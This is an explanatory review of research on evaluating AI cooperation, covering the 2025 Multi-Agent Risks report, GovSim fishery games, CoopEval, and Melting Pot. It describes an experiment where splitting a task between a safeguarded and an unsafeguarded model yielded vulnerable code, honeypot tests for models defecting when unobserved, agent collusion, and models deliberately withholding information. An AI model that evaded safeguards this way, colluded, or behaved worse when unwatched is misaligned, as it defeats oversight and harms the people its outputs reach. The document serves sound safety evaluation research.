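# Evaluating the cooperative and multi-agent capabilities and dispositions of AI systems

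## What the 2025 report asked evaluators to measure

An evaluation of an AI system tests what it can do and how it behaves, usually before release. Most evaluations give one system a single task or user, but evaluations of cooperation add other parties with their own goals. A researcher places a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in a game, a market or a shared fishery with people or other AI systems, and scores how well each participant does. These tests matter more as companies deploy AI agents, which are programs that act for a person or firm over many steps, because agents acting for different people will interact.

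*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what these tests should cover. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation in AI, published the report in February 2025. Its 44 authors include people from universities and from companies that build the systems, such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They complain, in both the summary and the conclusion, that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although those systems will soon interact.

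An experiment by Jones and colleagues, described in the report, shows what isolated testing can miss. The task was to write code with a security hole. Claude 3 Opus had the skill but would refuse harmful requests, while a version of Llama 2 70B with its safeguards broken would comply but was less skilled. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, so separate tests would have made both seem fairly safe. When the experimenters gave the hard but innocent-looking parts to Claude and the harmful parts to Llama, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

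### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to align their actions. To demonstrate this, the team trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

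Conflict here means any outcome that leaves a mutual gain unclaimed in a mixed-motive interaction, where the parties' interests are neither identical nor fully opposed. Economists describe such an outcome as off the Pareto frontier, meaning that someone could do better without anyone else doing worse. This definition is broader than the ordinary one, so a village that overfishes its lake until no fish are left is in conflict even if the villagers never argue.

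Collusion is cooperation where there should be none, so it should not count as a success for cooperative AI. For example, after German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, their margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% where only two stations competed.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, since agents that share a goal have no reason to lie about their plans. Better models will not eliminate conflict and collusion, because these come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents may act on those incentives more effectively.

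Many conflicts have the structure of a social dilemma, a mixed-motive interaction in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act selfishly. An AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can choose later, is a small example. GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishery or a pasture, is a larger one. The simplest is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs it looks like this:

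| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose A and B each care only about their own payoff. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Neither has made a mistake, so more intelligence alone would not lead them to cooperate.

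### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A model that defects in this game may have misread the payoffs, or it may have read them perfectly and preferred the 5. An evaluator who sees only the move cannot tell. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a page for grant applicants, draws the line between what a system can do and what it tends to do. A cooperative capability is something a system can do to reach mutual gains, such as modelling the other players or making a promise they will believe. A disposition is what it tends to do when several courses are open to it. (The foundation's word is "propensity".)

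To measure a capability, the evaluator tells the model to get the best joint result and checks whether it succeeds. To measure a disposition, the evaluator leaves the choice open and checks whether the model behaves the same way when the partners, stakes and wording change. Hammond and colleagues point out that capabilities and dispositions are not fully independent, since an agent might become deceptive only once it has learned to deceive reliably.

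Their main illustration is an experiment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), in which groups of twelve agents, all running on the same language model, play the donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the agents pair off at random, one agent in each pair gives up as much as it likes, and its partner receives twice that amount. A donation therefore increases the group's total but leaves the donor with less. No two agents meet twice, so a donor cannot be repaid by the same partner and can judge that partner only by its reputation. The donor is told how much its partner gave in its last turn as donor, how much the recipient of that donation had given before that, and so on for at most three steps back. After twelve rounds the richer half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game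 starts again, for ten generations.

According to Hammond and colleagues, Claude populations cooperated at rates of about 80 to 90% throughout, GPT-4 populations started near 70% and declined, and Gemini populations cooperated least, often below 60%. They write that the gap suggests dispositions can play a critical part, because the models started with similar capabilities.

The report's percentages are unreliable because Vallinder and Hughes give no such rates. They score a group by the average resources its agents hold at the end. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher than GPT-4o, the reverse of the order in the report, even though Hughes is an author of both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did come first, but less consistently than the report's figures suggest. Cooperation failed to develop in two of its five runs. Those two groups began with average donations of 44% and 47%, while the three that succeeded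 began with 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold below which a group will end in mutual defection. Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, but they do show that the same model can produce very different outcomes.

These results are also weak evidence of a disposition. Nobody checked that the three models had similar capabilities, and the difference in price suggests they did not, since a run cost $10.21 with Claude and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The instructions also told every agent to maximise its own units, so a generous group may simply have been better at working out how all its members could gain. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the ranking is out of date. The design is still useful because it can detect changes that a test of a single conversation would miss, such as all five GPT-4o groups becoming slightly poorer over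 the generations.

In a second version of the game, donors could also give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of a partner's. The option to punish free-riders can support cooperation among people. Groups of Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average than without the option, while groups of Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

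Hammond and colleagues discuss commitment at more length than the other cases. An agent commits itself by making it impossible to back out, or by ensuring that it would lose something if it did. The commitment is credible when others believe that the agent will follow through. A commitment can work as a promise. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose that A binds itself, before B moves, to a rule that B can check. If the rule is "I cooperate if you do, and defect if you defect", B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates and both get 3.

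A could instead commit to a harsher rule, under which it defects if B defects but cooperates only 40% of the time if B cooperates. B can then expect 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from cooperating, which is more than the 1 it would get from defecting, so B cooperates. A can expect 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. This is extortion, and it requires no skill from A beyond what the promise required. Both results lie on the Pareto frontier, so an evaluator who counted only conflict in the report's sense would find nothing wrong with either.

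The report's example outside the game is ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. A high score for making credible commitments is therefore good or bad depending on what the system tends to use them for. The Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that it especially values measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses of a capability. It has also funded a project at Uppsala University on ways to measure the coercive capabilities of AI systems.

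### Four requests

Four of the requests that Hammond and colleagues make bear directly on tests of cooperation.

Request 1 is for evaluators to test models with diverse co-players, meaning the other agents in an interaction. A model may cooperate well with agents that share its aims but do badly once a malicious one joins. Evaluators would therefore generate many kinds of partner and check whether good behaviour carries over from one kind to the next, which is the idea behind Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not do this, since all the agents in each group ran on the same model. Such groups also pose a problem because a player who knows that its opponent is a near-copy can reason that the two will probably choose alike. Cooperation is then the better choice, since they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The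 same model might defect against a stranger without any change in its character.

Request 2 is for test environments that include chances to defect unobserved. The report calls these honeypots. An agent gets an opportunity to cheat the others in a setting that implies nobody is monitoring it. Defection there would show evaluators, before release, that the model may behave worse when it believes it is unobserved. The method depends on the model believing the opportunity is real, because a model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason alone. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, one fellow will develop a multi-agent test bed with honeypot agents that probe for collusion.

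Request 3 is for comparisons of training schemes, which Hammond and colleagues call perhaps the most important direction in this area. They ask whether agents rewarded for beating others are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own results. The prisoner's dilemma gives a reason to think so. If each player is rewarded for its lead over the other, mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 3 = 0, mutual defection is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 0 = 5, so mutual cooperation is no longer better than mutual defection. Whether language models trained this way would try to beat others in other tasks is an empirical question, as is whether any such effect would survive further training, which the report also asks. Another question is whether agents with similar training data are better at predicting each other, and hence at cooperating or colluding. In early 2025,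 Hammond and colleagues found these questions largely unanswered. Outsiders will struggle to answer them for the leading models, because the comparison requires control over training.

Request 4 is for simulations that have been checked against real deployments. A simulation with many copies of a leading model is expensive, and one cheap enough to run and analyse may be too crude to predict anything. As a compromise, the report suggests picking a narrow domain and training smaller models to stand in for the large ones. Someone would still have to show that the smaller models behave like the large ones, and that the simulated market or network behaves like a real one, which requires real ones to compare with. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a single actor still directed most agent teams, and ecosystems of agents that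 answer to different owners were only beginning to appear.

### Three obstacles

Hammond and colleagues are frank that their requests are hard to meet, and they name three obstacles in their discussion of governance.

Obstacle 1 is contamination and weak validity, which tests of groups inherit from tests of single systems. Contamination means that the test, or something very like it, was in the model's training data. The prisoner's dilemma is an obvious candidate, since it appears often in economics textbooks and a model trained on them may give the textbook answer. Vallinder and Hughes raise a similar concern about their own comparison, since a given game may be common in one model's training data and rare in another's. A test is valid if it measures what the evaluator thinks it measures and its results apply outside the test. For example, a model's generosity with imaginary units may not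 predict how it would negotiate a real contract.

Obstacle 2 is that the threat models, the step-by-step accounts of how a harm would come about, are unsettled. Evaluators who test whether a model could help make a biological weapon have a fairly definite harm in mind and can check which steps the model makes easier. Researchers are still working out how interacting agents would cause harm. Until they do, it is hard to say which game results should worry a regulator, or how bad a score would have to be before anyone delayed a release.

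The third obstacle is that developers may be reluctant to test their agents together. Agents from rival companies will interact in the real world, so the companies may need to coordinate their safety tests, but Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial sensitivity could prevent this. This is a prediction, and they cite no case of a company refusing. It is plausible, because each company could learn from a joint test where the other's agent is weak. They propose that governments broker the tests through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

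In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. The 2025 report was one of three papers behind the call. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists realistic test beds as one of four priority areas and gives autumn 2026 as the date for awards. In September 2026 the foundation's *New Memo* still listed evaluations of how agents behave around other systems as something to develop.

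## Repeated games and shared resources

Researchers test a language model on a game by describing the game in text and asking for a move. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Its prompt for the prisoner's dilemma gives the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 but labels the two moves neutrally, for example J for cooperating and F for defecting. The prompt also states that there will be ten rounds and lists both players' moves so far. A program reads the model's answer, adds the round to the history and prompts the model again. The co-player may be another model, a copy of the same one, or a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The usual score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated.

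### When cooperation is plain self-interest

That score is hard to read, because in a repeated game a selfish player may cooperate too. Suppose A faces a partner who cooperates until A defects once and then defects for ever, a strategy known as the grim trigger. Let w be the weight A puts on the next round relative to the current one, which can stand for A's patience or for the chance that there will be a next round. A's two courses are worth:

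- cooperate throughout: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)
- defect from now on: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both by (1 − w) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, which simplifies to w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A player who cares only about its own points should therefore cooperate with this partner when the chance of another round is at least 50%.

A model that cooperates in a one-shot game has misread the game, expects its partner to reason exactly as it does, or values something besides its own points. In a repeated game, it may cooperate only because it expects to earn more points in later rounds.

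Announcing the last round changes this again, because nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so a selfish player defects there. Cooperating in round 9 then can't secure cooperation in round 10, so a selfish player defects in round 9 too, and the same argument (backward induction) applies to every earlier round. People don't play like that, but according to Affonso only 10 to 20% typically still cooperate in the final round.

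The models differed sharply in round 10, the only round in which cooperation could not be repaid. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round 1 and still did so 56.9% of the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9%, stayed above 54% through round 9, and dropped to zero in round 10. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% in every round. Gemini 3 Pro's average over the whole game (about 56%) was much closer to Claude Opus 4.6's (71.5%) than to GPT-5 Nano's (1.5%), even though it behaved like GPT-5 Nano in the final round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but concedes that they may just not apply backward induction.

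The models were much more alike in other games. In coordination games, where players gain by matching each other, they all scored between 0.62 and 0.85, and their scores were also similar in competitive games. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, which suggests that training influences cooperation.

Cooperation rates also changed between versions, so each rate describes only the model and version tested. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive releases. Affonso reports a 33-fold fall for OpenAI, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but part of that fall comes from switching from Mini models to the smaller Nano ones. Among Mini models alone, the rate fell from 50.3% to 6.3%, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

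The result is also specific to one game. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025) for the point that models behave differently from round to round, under different incentives, and when the same game is worded differently.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

If selfish players cooperate only when it pays, a designer can try to make it pay. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of doing so, using six models and four social dilemmas. Without any help, every model defected throughout in the single-round games, whether it was large or small and whether or not it reasoned at length before answering. The team then added one mechanism at a time:

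- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a fixed probability after each round, so nobody knows which round is the last.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners but see each new partner's record, much as in the donor game of Vallinder and Hughes.
- **Mediation.** A player may hand its move to a mediator whose plan is public.
- **Contract.** Players may agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

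CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma can illustrate how mediators and contracts work. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for itself. If B plays for itself, A loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator defects for A. Now suppose instead that the players sign a contract requiring anyone who defects against a cooperator to transfer 2 to that cooperator. The defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

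Contracts and mediation worked best, while repetition did much worse once the co-players varied. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which high-scoring models spread at the expense of the others, cooperation under the mechanisms rose. Most of the models' written justifications appealed at least partly to their own payoff. CoopEval therefore mainly tests capability, specifically whether a selfish player can find the cooperative outcome when the rules support one. The universal defection in single rounds seems at odds with Claude's 57% cooperation rate in Affonso's last round, though that round followed nine rounds of shared history.

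Better reasoning does not reliably improve cooperation. One of CoopEval's dilemmas is a public goods game in which three players each hold one unit and may put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half and the players split it equally, so a contributor gives up 1 and gets 0.5 back from it. Everyone ends with 1.5 if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied public goods games in which players could also pay to punish free-riders. According to Borah's summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), models trained to reason step by step opted out of punishing and free-rode more than other models. This lowered their own payoffs as well as the group's.

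### GovSim

Matrix games have no conversation and no resource that can run out. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, added both in GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. In its best-known version five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. The instructions tell each agent to maximise its income in the long run, at $1,000 a ton, and mention "many months" without naming a last one. A month goes like this:

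1. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch.
2. The program removes all the catches at once. If the agents want more than the lake holds, it hands out single tons at random among those still asking until the lake is empty.
3. A moderator announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it freely and note what they want to remember.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake has collapsed and the run is over. Otherwise it ends after 12 months.

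If every agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and double to 100 before the next month. The fish last all 12 months, and the group catches 600 tons. If every agent takes 12, the first month leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80, and the second leaves 20, which grow to 40. In month 3 the agents ask for 60 tons and get the last 40. The total is 160 tons, so taking two extra tons per agent each month reduces the group's catch by nearly three-quarters.

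A single greedy agent does better than that unless the others respond, which makes the lake a social dilemma. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in one month while the others take 10 each. The lake recovers only to 80 tons, and to refill it the group must cut its next catch from 50 tons to 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent lands 26 tons instead of 20, and each of the others lands 16.

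Piatti and colleagues report several scores because no single one captures the outcome. Survival time is the number of months before collapse, and survival rate is the share of runs that reach month 12. Gain is the catch per agent, which they calculate can be at most 120 tons. Efficiency compares the group's catch with the 600 tons it could have caught. They also measure how equally the agents shared the catch and how often an agent took more than its sustainable share. A group can do well on one score and poorly on another. In the fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both survived every run, but GPT-4o's agents left a lot of fish uncaught, catching about 71 tons each compared with about 109 for GPT-4-turbo's.

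The original study tested 15 models in the fishery and in two versions with the same mathematics, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Most of them emptied the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, surviving eight of 15 runs (53.3%). Results also differed widely between settings. GPT-4-turbo survived all five runs in the fishery but none in the pasture, where it lasted two months. Piatti and colleagues suspect that the pasture is harder to reason about, because the agents have to track both sheep and grass. A difference in willingness to conserve seems less likely, since a model that wanted to conserve fish would presumably also want to conserve grass.

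The study also tested a remedy from moral philosophy, the question "what if everybody did that?", which added four months of survival on average. The actual prompt was more specific than that question. It stated the largest catch per agent that the lake could sustain and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it. This gave the limit to agents that had failed to work it out, so the improvement may come more from that information than from moral reasoning.

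Two teams repeated the work a year later. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that large models kept the fishery going with or without the extra sentence, while small ones failed without it. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a strong player, could lead the weaker GPT-4o-mini to fish with more restraint when the two were mixed. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning outperformed general models of similar size. The games differ, so this need not contradict the free-riding result. In the fishery, an agent that thinks several months ahead has its own reasons to hold back, whereas contributing to a public good loses money at once unless the others respond.

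### Unequal power and self-made rules

Several 2026 studies changed GovSim's rules and used newer models. Borah's version has four agents, no discussion and a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to that cap. When all four agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5 and o3, kept the pool from collapsing in every run. This does not show that they would do as well in GovSim, because Borah's agents also earn a quarter of whatever stays in the pool each round, which rewards restraint. Even GPT-4o-mini sustained the pool in every run, although Curvo and colleagues had found it weak in the original fishery.

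Borah then made one agent a king, who moves last and may take everything left. GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to zero, and its groups lasted 3.8 rounds on average. Its four agents together earned 185, compared with 925 under equal power. Even if the king had received all 185, it would have earned less than the average agent did under equal power, about 231. GPT-4o still survived every run with a king. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share. Borah's agents know how many rounds remain, and Gemini 3 Pro showed the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma.

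Other researchers let the agents choose leaders or make laws. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates proposed a fishing policy and the other agents voted. Elected leadership increased survival time by 128.6% and a measure of group welfare by 55.4%. The prompts gave the candidates personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive, so the experiment is better evidence about elections than about the models' own inclinations.

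In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write binding laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. Each agent needs seven tons of fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm ran eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times each. When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 runs with law-making (75%) lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving, compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) without it. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.211 after correcting for six comparisons).

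In the harshest setting, the lake shrank until it could sustain a catch of only 28 tons, enough to feed four agents at seven tons each. Law-making barely helped there, with one success in 40 runs compared with none without it. Across all the settings, agents often proposed exiling a named member but passed only 1.6% of those bills. Rehm then took one exile law and varied when it would take effect. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody.

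It isn't obvious which vote is cooperative. Rehm's main score counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group has exiled someone. Giving the agents a treasury of 100 units produced 11 successes in 40 runs, and so did letting them reason at greater length. Ten of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five members, while all 11 with longer reasoning succeeded by exiling someone.

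Agents also failed under scarcity in a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own power supply running. The agents could not communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand stayed within its maximum regrowth rate, and all drained it when demand was higher. The researchers calculated that selfish but patient players, who gave the next round 0.95 times the weight of the current one, would have sustained the reserve. The models behaved as if they gave the future less weight, and ran short of power later in the run. All three are small versions or mid-range releases, so larger models may plan better.

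### Unable or unwilling

The lake's fish stock may collapse because the agents are greedy or because they cannot calculate a sustainable catch. To distinguish these causes, Piatti and colleagues tested each model separately on the skills the game requires, such as predicting next month's stock. When asked to choose a sustainable catch without a group to talk to, models got it right at most 30% of the time, and their accuracy on this test explained 92% of the variation in survival time. The models of 2024 therefore failed in GovSim largely because they lacked the necessary skills.

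Scores also depend on how agents are told to reason. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without discussion and compared two sets of reasoning instructions. The total gain was 207 when each agent tried to predict the others, and 400 when each worked out a division of labour from the shared situation. Since changing the instructions nearly doubled the score, it can't be measuring the model's disposition alone.

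In Borah's games with kings, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini could work out how much an agent could sustainably take but did not act on it. It scored 100% on questions about this, yet its groups collapsed almost immediately once there was a king.

Good scores are ambiguous in the same way. A model that cooperates in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma may be generous, or it may not have noticed that it was the last round. If it didn't notice, a more capable successor might stop cooperating without any change in values.

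One way to avoid this problem is to choose a task in which an agent loses nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model 20 rounds to complete tasks that each need four pieces of information. The pieces start scattered among the agents, and a public directory lists who holds what. Asking and sending are free, and the sender keeps its own copy. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. An agent gains nothing by withholding information, so there is no dilemma. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completes about 204 tasks.

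Eight models achieved between 6% (GPT-4.1-mini) and 79% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of that total. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Performance had almost no correlation with general capability, measured by public leaderboard ratings (r = 0.16), though with only eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

To separate the two kinds of failure, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program makes all the requests, the model mainly has to send what others ask for, so a poor result points to a lack of cooperation. When a program answers all the requests, the model has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks, so a poor result points to a lack of competence. The scores are percentages of what perfect play achieves:

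| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests cooperation) | Sending automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both do badly when left to themselves, for opposite reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash sends others the information they need but does its own tasks poorly. o3 does its tasks almost perfectly once it has the information it needs, but its copies don't send that information to one another.

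The o3-mini row is a reason not to read the table too literally. When o3-mini made its own requests, it answered 94.6% of those it received, so it does not appear to have been withholding. Its output fell by two-thirds when the program made the requests instead, although this should have made the task easier. The program asks every holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have handled that many requests poorly. If so, the test partly measures competence as well as cooperation.

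Yadav and colleagues have two further reasons to think that some of the withholding was deliberate. The private reasoning of the weaker performers included explicit decisions to hold information back. And although the original instructions had already told the models to cooperate, those that had withheld information began to share it when senders were paid a small bonus for each truthful piece, so they had been able to send it all along.

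## Tests with unfamiliar partners: Melting Pot and the Concordia Contest

In most of the GovSim experiments, every agent ran on the same model. A released agent will also meet agents built by other people, and two competent agents can still fail when they have to work together.

In a small driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two copies of GPT-3.5 with opposite rules for making way usually blocked the ambulance. Either rule would have worked if both drivers had followed it, so a test of one model on its own would probably have found nothing wrong. Opposite rules were likely to clash, and Hammond and colleagues concede that the set-up may not reflect real driving. But real agents may also have conventions that their partners don't share, and no time to announce them.

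Unfamiliar players are less of a problem in pure competition. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent with an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a minimum payoff whatever its opponent does, so its designer can ignore who the opponent is. Games with common interests often have many good but incompatible solutions, and an agent has to work out which one its partners are using.

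### Melting Pot

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested agents with partners that were not in the agents' training, just as researchers test image classifiers on pictures that were not in the training data. They built Melting Pot for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. The agents they tested were small neural networks that saw each game as pixels and used no language.

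A Melting Pot substrate is a map and its rules, without any agents. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population of co-players, which the evaluators train in advance and keep hidden. Developers may train their own agents, called focal agents, on the substrate for as long as they like. The focal agents meet the background population only during the test, when they can no longer learn.

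One substrate, Clean Up, has seven players, who earn one point for each apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard beside a river that steadily fills with pollution, and they stop growing when the pollution passes a certain level. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, which means giving up time for eating apples. Everyone gains from a clean river, so each player would rather someone else cleaned it.

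What a focal agent should do depends on who else is there. Four of the scenarios show this:

| Focal agents | Background players | Mode | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 that clean and rarely eat | Visitor | Eat, and leave the cleaning to them |
| 4 | 3 that only eat | Resident | Keep the river clean without their help |
| 3 | 4 that eat for 250 steps, then clean for 250 | Visitor | Clean while they eat, eat while they clean |
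| 6 | 1 that cleans only if at least two others do | Resident | Keep two focal agents cleaning and accept a third cleaner |

In visitor mode the focal agents are in the minority, and the scenario usually tests whether they can recognise and adopt the local custom. In resident mode they are the majority, and the scenario tests whether the cooperation they have built among themselves continues when a few strangers join. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic.

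An agent that has learned the unforgiving grim trigger strategy does badly with the turn-takers. It sees four players eating, gives up on cleaning, and never finds out that they were about to take their turn. In the scenario with one conditional cleaner, the background player joins in when two focal agents clean, although two cleaners are usually the most efficient number. If a focal agent then stops because three is too many, the background player stops too, and the one remaining cleaner can't keep up with the pollution. The group therefore does best when all three keep cleaning, despite the wasted effort.

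The main score is the average reward of the focal agents and excludes the background players' rewards. Focal agents placed among the altruists therefore score best by letting them do all the work. A high score shows that an agent did well among strangers, but not necessarily that it cooperated with them. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how much the background players earn and how equally they share it.

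The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) increased these to over 50 and over 250. Both teams tried three learning algorithms. They trained some agents for their own reward and others, called prosocial, for the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse in the tests.

The stag hunt shows one reason. A player who hunts stag gets 4 if its partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always gets 2, so hunting stag is worth it only if the partner does so at least half the time. In the 2021 tests, two of the prosocial algorithms did as well as their selfish versions in training. But they had learned only to cooperate, and their performance was closer to random play when they met defectors. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. These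 results are early evidence on the report's question about training schemes, though they come from small networks that learned each game from scratch.

The scores can be misleading. The algorithm that came last of the three in 2021 came first in 2022, and Agapiou and colleagues think the main cause was a component they had added for handling rewards of very different sizes. Scores also run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, so in a coin-collecting game where the random player did very badly, every trained agent looked good, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random player beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks.

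### Language models in the same games

Later researchers have often used Melting Pot's games without its hidden partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained and tested reinforcement-learning agents only on the original games because it studied cooperative performance rather than generalisation. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trained small language models on two of the games, Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

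In Commons Harvest, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. A player alone has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the game is nearly over, but when others are playing, each has a reason to take it before somebody else does. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón et al., 2024) tested agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this game and found them inclined to cooperate but poor at working together.

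Much stronger models still have trouble with harder versions of both games. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The agents can't talk to each other and have to discover hidden rules, keeping notes over five attempts at the same map. In the new Clean Up, for example, players can combine tools in 16 ordered pairs, but only seven pairs have any effect. Which pairs work and what each one does change between episodes, so there are 16 × 15 × … × 10 = 57,657,600 possible sets of rules.

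Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games when each team consisted of five copies of one model. But every team eventually used up the apples in the new Commons Harvest, and fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning in the new Clean Up.

Guo and colleagues also had five different models play together. One cooperative agent could keep the river clean, though doing so lowered its score, but it could not save the orchard in Commons Harvest. This is probably because a single agent can clean the river for everyone, while any apples it leaves on the tree can be eaten by the others. The mixed group tests models with partners unlike themselves, but the test is less controlled than Melting Pot's because nobody designed the co-players to be altruists or free-riders. Each model also played only three configurations of each game.

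### The Concordia Contest

After a contest on Melting Pot, several of the same researchers adapted the method to natural language for a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 contest, which the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored.

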